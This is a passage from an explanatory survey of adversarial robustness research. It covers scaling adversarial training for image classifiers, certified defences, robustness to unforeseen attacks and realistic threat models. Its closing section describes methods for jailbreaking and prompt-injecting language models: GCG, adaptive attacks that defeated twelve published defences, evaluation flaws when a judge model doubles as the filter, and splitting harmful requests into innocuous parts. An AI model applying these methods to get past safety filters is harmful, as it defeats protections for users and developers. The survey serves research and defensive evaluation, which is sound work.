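where the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data set grows. The last term depends only on image quality, so it remains even with unlimited parameters and images.

The fitted constants imply that a larger computing budget should be divided so that network size and data set size grow at about the same rate, provided the images are good. The previous record holder had used too large a network and too few images. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million reached 71.59%, about one point more than the old record. The 73.71% network used a larger budget of more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train on 500 million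 samples, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones.

Image quality limits what further computation can achieve. With images from one of the best generators, the fitted formula predicts a loss of at least 0.56, however much computation is used. With perfect images, it predicts a lower loss, 0.53, after 10²⁵ operations.

Even with perfect images, the predicted robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ operations. That is up to a billion times the computation used for their best network, and would take 25,000 data-centre GPUs about 3,000 years.

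The practical conclusion that nobody will reach 90% by scaling up this recipe is sound. The exact ceiling is much less certain, because it depends on extending a fitted curve far beyond the experiments. The curve also describes only WideResNets with one form of adversarial training. The vision transformer needed different settings, and a better algorithm could follow a different curve. Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient algorithms and better architectures.

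### When the attack changes the right answer

Because of the predicted ceiling, the researchers tested whether people could classify the attacked images. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled the altered versions of these images and marked their confidence as high or low, then did the same for the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the altered images.

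On average, the three people were 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered images than on the originals, and each lost at least 21 points. They labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly, while GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. Assuming they would have labelled all of the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most labellers chose the same wrong class, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of that class. The rest no longer showed anything clearly. The invalid images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, since the right answer has arguably changed. Without them, the network's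 score rises to 79.49% and the average human score to 96.46%.

This is good evidence that a budget of 8/255 is too large for some 32×32 images. It also qualifies Yang and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 images of different classes lie almost seven times that budget apart. They measured distances between existing photographs, but a picture that people would assign to another class can be much closer to a given photograph than any existing photograph of that class is.

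The agreement between the 90% ceiling and the 90.46% human score is weaker evidence. The human score depends on which network AutoAttack attacked, since people could make errors only on images that had already fooled it. The score also does not measure human robustness, because nobody searched for perturbations that fool people. The corrected network score may hide real errors, because it drops an image when the attack produces an invalid version, even though another perturbation within the budget may still fool the network while leaving the object recognisable. Three labellers from one research team are also too few to estimate the share of invalid images precisely.

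### More classes and larger images

Robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10. The top model on RobustBench has 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% standard accuracy at the same budget. Wu and colleagues' transformer reached 44.07% robust accuracy and 82.45% standard accuracy.

On ImageNet, where the perturbation budget is 4/255, the leaderboard's top entry has 78.80% standard accuracy and 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack. The second figure may be too high, because the entry uses MeanSparse, an added component whose apparent benefit on CIFAR-10 disappeared under an adaptive attack.

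Two results not on the leaderboard are well ahead of its best entry. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web. Their method, AdvXL, reduces computation by doing most of the training on small images with a weak attack. The final network was trained on 5.12 billion samples at 84×84 pixels and fewer than 1% as many at higher resolutions with a stronger attack. In a smaller experiment, pre-training on images with half the width and height used a quarter of the computation and lowered robust accuracy by only two points.

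AdvXL reached 71.0% robust accuracy, 11.4 points above the previous record, and Wang and colleagues list its standard accuracy as 83.9%. Wu, Huang and colleagues later reported 71.54% robust accuracy in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025). The usual ImageNet test has 5,000 images, which gives such scores a standard error of about 0.6 points, so neither method is clearly better.

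### The cost in ordinary errors

The CIFAR-10 leader has a standard accuracy of 93.68%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so it makes about twelve times as many errors on unaltered images. The gap on the leaderboard is only 1.1 points because the ordinary network listed there is far from the best, as Bunzel (2026) points out in *VanillaBench*.

Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust networks were 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, both in the ℓ∞ norm. The gap was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, or 14.0 when he used only exact matches. About half of his matches are approximate, and some robust networks were trained on extra data, so adversarial training could reduce accuracy by somewhat more or less than these figures.

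Combining networks can recover some of the lost standard accuracy. MixedNUTS, an entry on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one. Its standard accuracy of 83.08% is almost eight points higher than the leader's, while its robust accuracy of 41.80% is less than one point lower.

### Proof by bounding every layer

All the scores so far could fall if someone invents a better attack, but a certificate would still hold.

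Bound propagation obtains certificates by tracking the range of possible values through the network. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, each colour value lies between x − ε and x + ε. If the ranges entering a layer have midpoints m and half-widths r, multiplying by weights W and adding constants b produces ranges with midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. After the last layer, the calculation gives a lower bound on the right class's lead over each other class. If all these bounds are positive, no allowed perturbation can change the answer.

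The bound is exact for a single linear layer. For the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, it gives a largest change of 0.96, which the best attack achieves.

With more layers, the ranges become too wide. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one unit computes 3x, another computes 2x, and the right class's lead is the first minus the second minus 0.2. The lead equals x − 0.2, so it is at least 0.2. But the ranges only show that the first unit is at least 1.2 and the second is at most 1.2, which gives a lower bound of 1.2 − 1.2 − 0.2 = −0.2. The proof fails because it allows x to be 0.4 for one unit and 0.6 for the other. A tighter method called CROWN carries formulas in x through the network instead of ranges. It finds the correct bound here, but it has to approximate whenever a ReLU could be either on or off.

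When a proof of this kind fails, the classifier may or may not be robust on that image. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) therefore also reports accuracy under attack, which is an upper limit on the share of images that an exhaustive method such as Reluplex could certify.

Developers can also train a network so that simple bounds work well. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a procedure that applies the training loss to the proved leads instead of the network's actual scores. The certified budget starts at zero and rises to 8/255 over the first 100 of 200 passes through the data. The network learns weights whose ranges stay narrow, which rules out many that would have made it more accurate.

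The provable entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a five-layer network from 2020, gives up accuracy in exchange for proof. It is certified robust on 32.24% of images and classifies 32.64% correctly under attack, so its robustness is uncertain on only 40 of the 10,000 images. But its standard accuracy is 44.73%, less than half the leader's. Mądry and colleagues' network has nearly twice the provable network's standard accuracy and scores 11 points higher under attack, though without any proof of robustness.

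Much of the research on certified training still uses small networks and often smaller perturbation budgets. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses seven-layer networks, with budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) leaves CIFAR-10 at 8/255 out of its comparison of progress in certified training, because a different approach has long performed best in that setting.

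### Proof by limiting how fast scores can change

That approach uses the Lipschitz constant, a number K such that moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most Kr. If the sign of a two-class network's score f(x) decides the class of an image x, no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/K can change that class. For the linear classifier above, K in the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, about 0.55. An image with a score of 0.5 therefore has a certified radius of about 0.90.

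For a deep network, a valid K is the product of the constants of its layers. If the bound for each of 20 layers is 10% too high, the product can be nearly seven times too high, which shrinks the certified radius by the same factor. Designers avoid this by using layers that preserve distances exactly, such as rotations.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built much larger networks from such layers. They kept the weight matrices as rotations or reflections throughout training and combined them with simple shifts of the image features. The table compares their best results with those of BRONet, a leading Lipschitz network from 2025. All radii are in the ℓ2 norm.

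| Data set | Radius | LipNeXt, standard accuracy | LipNeXt, certified accuracy | BRONet, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% | 67.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.42 | 63.6% | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | – |

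LipNeXt's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to that of the best adversarially trained networks and far above the older provable network's 44.73%. But the radii it certifies are small. Wu and colleagues' transformer has 86.06% accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, about 30 points higher than LipNeXt's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42. LipNeXt may be less robust, its proofs may miss images on which it is robust, or both.

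In a test on 400 ImageNet classes, widening a network's layers from 1,024 to 4,096 units raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Earlier Lipschitz networks had gained little from extra size.

### Proof by adding noise

Randomised smoothing can certify a network without looking inside it. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the winning class has a probability p above one half, the majority answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

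R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90% of noisy copies get the label "cat". In the worst case for the defender, the other 10% all lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the attack. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, that boundary is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the image. The attacker would have to move the image that far before half of the noisy copies crossed the boundary and "cat" could lose its majority.

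A tester can only estimate p. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses 100 noisy copies to choose the class and 10,000 more to estimate its probability, allowing a 0.1% chance that the estimate is too high. If 9,000 of the 10,000 agree, the safe estimate of p is about 0.89, and the radius falls to about 0.61. Even if all 10,000 agree, the radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ. Ten times as many copies would raise this limit only to about 3.8σ.

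These radii are too small to cover the usual ℓ∞ budget. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or 1.74. With σ at 0.5, certifying that distance would require p above 0.9997, and 10,000 copies are too few to establish that. With σ at 1, a p of 0.96 would be enough, but the noise would obscure most of the picture because colour values run only from 0 to 1. On a 224×224 image, even a smaller perturbation of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 6.1.

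In the norm it is designed for, smoothing does better than Lipschitz methods on large images. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists an older method, which combines smoothing with adversarial training, at 45.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1. That is twice LipNeXt's figure. The paper also reports that methods based on diffusion models do even better, but that its own method is 9 to 12 times faster than they are.

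*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at radius 1.5, both higher than the results of the methods it was compared with. It also reports 8.52% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2 with σ = 0.25. The standard formula could not certify a radius eight times σ with any practical number of samples, so this result must depend on a further argument.

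### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate applies only to changes within its own norm and budget, and a rotated image or a sticker on an object can easily fall outside both. A smoothing certificate also applies only to the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, not to a single run of the underlying network. Developers who want the guarantee therefore have to run the network many times for each image.

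A certificate proves that no alteration within the budget will change the network's answer, but not that the answer is correct. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, which testers can identify because the test images have labels. In use, a network can give a wrong answer with a valid certificate. An attacker who can exceed the budget could even search for an altered image that gets the wrong label with a large certified radius, so a certificate is not evidence that the input is unaltered.

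Keeping the same label can be a mistake if the perturbation budget is too large. Bartoldson and colleagues found perturbations within 8/255 that turned an image into a recognisable picture of another class. A network certified at that budget would have to give the altered picture its original label, which people would judge wrong.

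## Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to others?

Adversarial training against small ℓ∞ perturbations usually helps against other changes too, but much less, and against some of them hardly at all. A model's ℓ∞ robustness score also poorly predicts the size of that benefit. This is a problem because attackers can use changes the developer didn't train for.

### Other norms and larger budgets

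Robustness to one set of perturbations does not guarantee robustness to another set that it does not contain. For a 224×224 colour image, none of the following three sets contains another. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets an attacker change all 150,528 colour values slightly, which can produce a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to 6.1. An ℓ2 budget of 2 limits that norm more tightly, but the attacker can concentrate the change in a few values, for example by switching four of them from 0 to 1. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so a budget of 75 is enough to switch 75 values from 0 to 1.

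Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained networks only against ℓ∞ perturbations and tested them with AutoAttack in all three norms. The table shows four of their networks and an older ResNet-50 that they tested for comparison.

| Network | Standard accuracy | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.88% | 33.18% | 18.88% | 3.82% |
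| ConvNeXt-T | 72.40% | 48.60% | 38.02% | 14.88% |
| ConvNeXt-T, new first layers | 72.72% | 49.46% | 48.42% | 24.52% |
| ConvNeXt-B, new first layers | 75.90% | 56.14% | 49.12% | 23.34% |
| ViT-B, new first layers | 76.30% | 54.66% | 56.30% | 32.06% |

The budgets in different norms are not equally hard to withstand, so comparisons down a column are more informative than comparisons along a row. ConvNeXt-T normally begins by cutting the image into separate 4×4 patches. Replacing that step with two layers of overlapping filters raised ℓ∞ robustness by less than one point but ℓ2 and ℓ1 robustness by about ten points each. Singh and colleagues do not know why. Heavier data augmentation on the original ConvNeXt-T raised ℓ∞ robustness by 4.9 points but lowered ℓ2 and ℓ1 robustness by 4.3 and 4.0 points, losses that a developer who measured only ℓ∞ robustness would have missed.

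It is also unclear which architecture's robustness carries over best. Vision transformers did best in Singh and colleagues' tests, but convolutional networks often did best in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025). That study compares 240 combinations of pretrained network, loss and fine-tuning procedure on six small data sets, again with ℓ∞ training and tests on ℓ1, ℓ2 and common corruptions.

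Robustness declines gradually as perturbations grow beyond the size used in training. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B, trained against perturbations of up to 4/255, had 56.1% robust accuracy at that size, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. Further training at 8/255 raised robust accuracy at 8/255 only to 33.2% and lowered standard accuracy from 75.9% to 71.7%.

### Snow, warping and coloured polygons

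Many changes that leave an object easy for a person to recognize are very large in any of these norms. Shifting an image with a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel can change values along the edge by 255/255, about 32 times the usual perturbation limit for CIFAR-10. Rotations, hue changes and stickers are also far outside the sets of perturbations used in training.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces a benchmark for attacks that a network was not trained to resist. Each attack A turns a picture x into an altered image A(x, δ). For example, A might draw snow over x, with δ setting the brightness of the snowflakes. Projected gradient descent searches for the most damaging δ within a limit. The benchmark covers ℓ1 perturbations, warping, fog, snow, striped noise and changes made inside the JPEG compression format. A network's score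 for each attack is its total accuracy across six attack strengths, as a percentage of the total achieved by networks trained against that attack.

In one study, researchers trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them against ℓ∞ attacks and six other attacks. An ordinary network averaged 14.0 on the six other attacks, and ℓ∞ training at 4/255 raised this to 42.3. Raising the training budget to 16/255 improved the score against ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average on the other six to 37.5. At 32/255, that average was 31.8. Stronger ℓ∞ training had begun to fit the network to ℓ∞ perturbations at the expense of robustness to the other attacks, and testing only with ℓ∞ attacks could not reveal this.

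Training in the ℓ2 norm did better, averaging 50.7. Training against both norms at once took twice the computation and reached only 50.9. Ordinary training on about a billion images raised one large network's score from 13.4 to 19.0. AugMix, a data-augmentation method, raised a smaller network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 with little extra computation.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues thoroughly revised the paper in 2023. They expanded the collection to nineteen attacks and chose eight for the main score, which is now a plain average of accuracies on ImageNet. They checked with human participants that the altered pictures kept their meaning. The table includes two of the eight. "JPEG" perturbs the compressed image, and "Kaleidoscope" lays coloured polygons over the picture.

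| Network | Adversarial training | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Average of eight | JPEG | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 5 | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 58.0% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | none | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 16.1% |
| DINOv2 | none | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 46.2% |

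Adversarial training clearly helps when networks of the same design are compared. It raised ResNet-50's average from 1.6% to 10.0% or more, and an ordinary ConvNeXt scored 9.7%, less than half the score of the adversarially trained version of the same size. But the benefit is concentrated in attacks that resemble fine noise. The ℓ∞-trained networks were wrong almost every time against coloured polygons, the attack in this set most like a sticker, while a larger network without adversarial training did considerably better.

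DINOv2, a model that learned from unlabelled images, has the top score, but this result needs some caution. PGD normally reduces the accuracy of networks without adversarial training to about 0%, so DINOv2's 15.3% suggests that the search missed errors. The eight other attacks use the same kind of search, so the 27.7% may also be too high. This doubt does not apply to the result for ConvNeXt-V2-large, because PGD caused an error on every image.

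Text classifiers show a similar pattern. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes a spam filter trained on messages with inserted or invisible characters. The filter also resisted unseen attacks of the same family, but it was much less robust to other attacks, especially those that replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. The paper calls this generalisation "class-bounded".

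### Corruptions, and the effect of scale

Croce and colleagues found that networks with higher ℓ∞ robustness also tend to cope better with common corruptions such as blur. In Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, networks that were more accurate on corrupted images also tended to be more accurate on random versions of their attacks, such as snow or warping. When PGD optimised these attacks, the pattern of accuracy across networks looked more like the pattern for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

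*Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that one model's advantage over another under a mild change can disappear when the same change becomes slightly stronger.

If adversarial training carries over so unevenly, larger models and data sets might be a better route to broad robustness. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, examined this with 36 image models, including ResNets, vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. The training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. None of the six groups of attacks used any knowledge of the model:

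- random shifts of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two families of semi-transparent geometric masks, modelled on those in image puzzles that websites use to keep out bots
- added objects
- common corruptions
- artistic renditions of the same classes

The measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. Across the models, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a success rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a rate 13.4 points lower. But large models are usually trained on large data sets, so each figure includes part of the other factor's effect. Fitting both factors together gives a reduction of 0.46 points for each tenfold increase in data and 12.53 points for each tenfold increase in model size. By that estimate, moving from the smallest data set to one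 about 18,000 times larger, the largest in the comparison, would lower the success rate by only two points if model size stayed the same.

The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million selected images, had the lowest rate, 10.3%. The best models trained on 22 billion web images nearly matched it. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that careful data selection matters more than quantity. This is plausible, but the 36 models also differ in architecture, training method and image resolution, and a fit to existing models cannot separate these causes.

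A more serious limitation is that none of the attacks uses gradients. The study therefore measures how often models fail under unusual conditions, but gives little evidence of how they would perform against an attacker who searches for failures. CLIP, for instance, could be robust to blur and still fail completely against an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Zimmerli and colleagues leave open whether their trends would hold for gradient attacks.

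A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on images with geometric masks learned to cope with masks of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not with masks in new colours. Six people tested on one of the hardest masks stayed above 93% accuracy at every opacity, while even the best models were only about 87% accurate at the highest opacity.

### What limits a real attacker?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most work on defences was solving the wrong problem. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only by a small amount in some norm. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, but found no convincing example.

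"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" sorts attackers by what constrains them. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to preserve its content, but can crop the picture or add a wide border because the viewers are on the attacker's side. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement, but can write the message from scratch. A person on a list of banned visitors needs a disguise that does not alarm the guards. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

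The usual example of a subtly altered stop sign is weak under this analysis, because an attacker who wants cars to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Both methods work in any light and require no knowledge of machine learning. Designers of driving systems already have to allow for missing signs.

Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' network for recognising handwritten digits, then the best defence against ℓ∞ perturbations of that data set. When they changed only the background, leaving the digit and its immediate surroundings alone, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single line at a random angle also fooled the network, with a median of six tries and no knowledge of how it worked.

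An attacker who can choose the starting image does not need to perturb it, since they can use any test image that the network already gets wrong. The leading robust CIFAR-10 network is weaker against this attacker than the best ordinary classifier, because the ordinary classifier makes far fewer errors on unaltered images.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with part of this. He argues that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models, all of which gradient attacks make possible. He thinks developers should estimate how often an attacker will be present. Suppose the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets every attacked image wrong and the robust one still gets 73.71% of them right. If attackers keep to ℓ∞ changes of at most 8/255, the robust network makes fewer errors overall when attacks account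 for more than 7.3% of inputs.

### Does failing the easy case settle the matter?

Defenders of small-perturbation research reply that a network that fails against an attacker who can change very little must also fail against one who can change more. This kind of robustness would then be necessary but not sufficient, as Croce and colleagues hold.

The reply is valid under a condition stated exactly in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022): T, the set of changes available to the real attacker, contains all of S, the set used in training, and more. The worst change in T is then at least as bad as the worst in S, so robust accuracy cannot be higher against T than against S.

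The person streaming the boxing match meets this condition, because someone who controls a digital file can add noise of 8/255 as well as crop the image. A detector that fails against the noise will therefore fail against this attacker, at least if the attacker knows enough about the detector to compute the noise. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign does not meet the condition, because a sticker cannot alter every pixel the camera records. For such threats, robustness to small perturbations is not even necessary. ConvNeXt-V2-large had 0.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations and still withstood more than a third of the warping attacks.

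This robustness is sufficient only if every change the attacker can make lies within S. None of the attackers that Gilmer and colleagues describe is limited to S, and the digit network shows how completely a defence can fail just outside its set. Small-perturbation robustness is therefore not sufficient against any of the threats they considered, though it is necessary against some threats.

The reply also doesn't justify focusing on ℓ∞ perturbations, because it applies equally to any other part of T. For example, a network that fails when someone draws a random line across the picture cannot withstand an attacker who may draw lines and make many other changes. Gilmer and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that developers should deal with simple, random changes first. The main advantage of ℓ∞ perturbations is convenience. The set has an exact definition, so researchers can build strong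 attacks within it and sometimes prove that none will succeed. Nobody has an equally exact definition of "any change that preserves the content". As a substitute, Gilmer and colleagues proposed keeping whole families of such changes out of training and using them only for tests, as Kang and colleagues did a year later.

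## Are large language models robust, and can that be measured?

Researchers who put enough effort into attacking a large language model nearly always succeed, and they cannot measure its robustness as reliably as they can measure an image classifier's. Most of their work concerns two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction, hidden in material the model reads (such as a web page), that the model follows against its user's wishes.

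In the 2025 workshop paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that a decade of work left even the problem of small image perturbations largely unsolved, and that the field has now moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They published a longer version in 2026 as *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

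### From images to text

Researchers can set a budget for image attacks, meaning a limit on how much the attacker may change the image, because a small change should not alter the correct label. Jailbreaks have no natural budget. Working instructions for a weapon are unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so a jailbreak has no original input to stay close to.

The rules for attackers are vague in other ways too. If a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but reveals no new weakness. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it. Nobody would study that attack on an image classifier, since anyone who can change the weights can make it inaccurate. It matters for language models because a damaged model may still give the attacker the one answer they want.

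An attack's success is also harder to define, because "harmful" has no formal meaning. Early studies judged success by searching replies for certain phrases. People without expert knowledge are not reliably better judges than this method, since they often cannot tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

Gradients are much less useful on text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each one into a list of numbers. Following the gradient changes those numbers slightly, but usually no token matches the new numbers. The attack has to switch to a different token, whose numbers are often so different that the gradient is no longer accurate. Nor can an attack try every string, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens.

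The best-known gradient attack on language models, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model to test them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG usually takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. By contrast, PGD can break an undefended image classifier in a few dozen steps.

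Defences are also weaker without a perturbation budget and a strong automatic attack. A certificate needs a precisely defined set of perturbations, and adversarial training needs a way to find the worst of them. Developers of language models mostly train against attacks they already know, or add filters.

Many leading models run only on their developers' servers, and Rando and colleagues note that developers often update them without saying so. Even announced changes complicate testing. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, queries on some topics went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). By July 1, Fable 5 had a new classifier to block a particular jailbreak technique, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). A tester who sent the same prompts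 in June and July would therefore have tested two different systems, both called Fable 5.

### When the judge is also the filter

Since nobody can define harm exactly, researchers usually use another language model to judge whether each reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues describe several problems with this. Many judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing harmful. An attack that works on the model may also cause the judge to make mistakes. If a defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge, the two will tend to miss the same harmful replies.

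The extreme case is a defence that uses the judge itself as its filter. Suppose a tester attacks an undefended model 1,000 times and gets 400 harmful replies. The judge flags 85% of harmful replies and 5% of harmless ones, which comes to 340 harmful replies and 30 harmless ones, so the measured attack success rate is 37%.

The first defence blocks every reply that the judge flags. When the same judge then grades the remaining replies, it flags none of them, so measured attack success is zero by construction, even though the 60 harmful replies that the judge missed still reach the user.

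A second defence uses a separate filter that catches 90% of harmful replies and blocks no harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the judge's. The filter lets through 40 harmful replies, and the judge flags 34 of them. The judge also flags 30 harmless replies, so the defence's measured rate is 6.4%.

| Defence | Harmful replies that reach the user | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|
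| None | 40.0% | 37.0% |
| Filter that uses the judge | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Separate filter | 4.0% | 6.4% |

The measurement ranks the two defences in the wrong order and would also miss any further deterioration. If attackers learned to write prompts whose harmful replies fooled the judge 80% of the time, 320 harmful replies would get past the first defence, and measured success would still be zero. The tester could avoid this by having people, or at least an unrelated model, check a sample of the replies the judge passed.

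A low attack success rate also means little unless the model remains useful, since no attack succeeds against a model that refuses every request. An image classifier's usefulness is easy to measure by its standard accuracy, but no single test can cover everything people use language models for.

### Twelve defences, tested again

Nasr and colleagues showed in October 2025 that published tests of language-model defences had become misleading. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Designers had usually tested them on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attacks that they ran briefly and did not adapt to the defence.

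The new attacks were adaptive. In most of them, a program with plenty of computing power proposed prompts, scored the results and used the scores to propose better ones. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand. The researchers checked every successful attack themselves to make sure it had not merely fooled an automatic judge.

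| Type of defence | Name | Success rate of automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Changes to the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | every case tested |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
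| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| Check that the attacker does not know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

By contrast, attacks from a benchmark's fixed list succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The rates in the table come from different benchmarks, so they do not show which defence is best. They also do not show how much computing power the attacks needed, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not limit it. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having, since they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

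On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them. This compares hundreds of people with a single algorithm, and AI agents have since designed stronger automated attacks, so the gap may now be smaller. With images, by contrast, a few lines of code find adversarial examples far better than any person. A strong automated attack is therefore a serious test of an image defence, but a language-model defence that survives one may still fail against a persistent person.

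Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers spend time trying to break their own defence by hand and make it easy for others to try, and that companies tell their human testers exactly how the defence works. A fixed list of attacks is a poor test because designers often train on similar examples, while a real attacker will look for something new. Image researchers had learned this by 2020, and Nasr and colleagues judge that testing of language models has fallen below the standard of a decade ago.

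### Is the pessimism justified?

Rando and colleagues record several opposing views, including that the problems look harder because researchers have finally turned to real ones. On this view, small perturbations were always a simplification, and developers actually face attackers who can type anything. This fairly answers Gilmer and colleagues' complaint that image research had no realistic attacker, but it does not help anyone measure progress. Rando and colleagues reply that a field that cannot solve precisely defined problems has little hope of solving vague ones. They suggest that researchers should state in each paper whether they aim to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding, and should use narrow, formal problems when the aim is understanding.

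Others argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier has to label some pictures "guacamole" and not others. But an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions and assemble the answers, so a rule about single replies is not enough. Some researchers hope to detect harmful behaviour from a model's internal activity, but similar detectors for adversarial images failed against later attacks, and the first such defences for language models have failed too.

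A more practical view is that developers can combine imperfect safeguards until failures are rare. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users but warn that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.

Many people in the field believe that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement against the strongest ones. Experiments with larger models and longer reasoning help show how far each claim holds.

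### Does extra computing power favour attack or defence?

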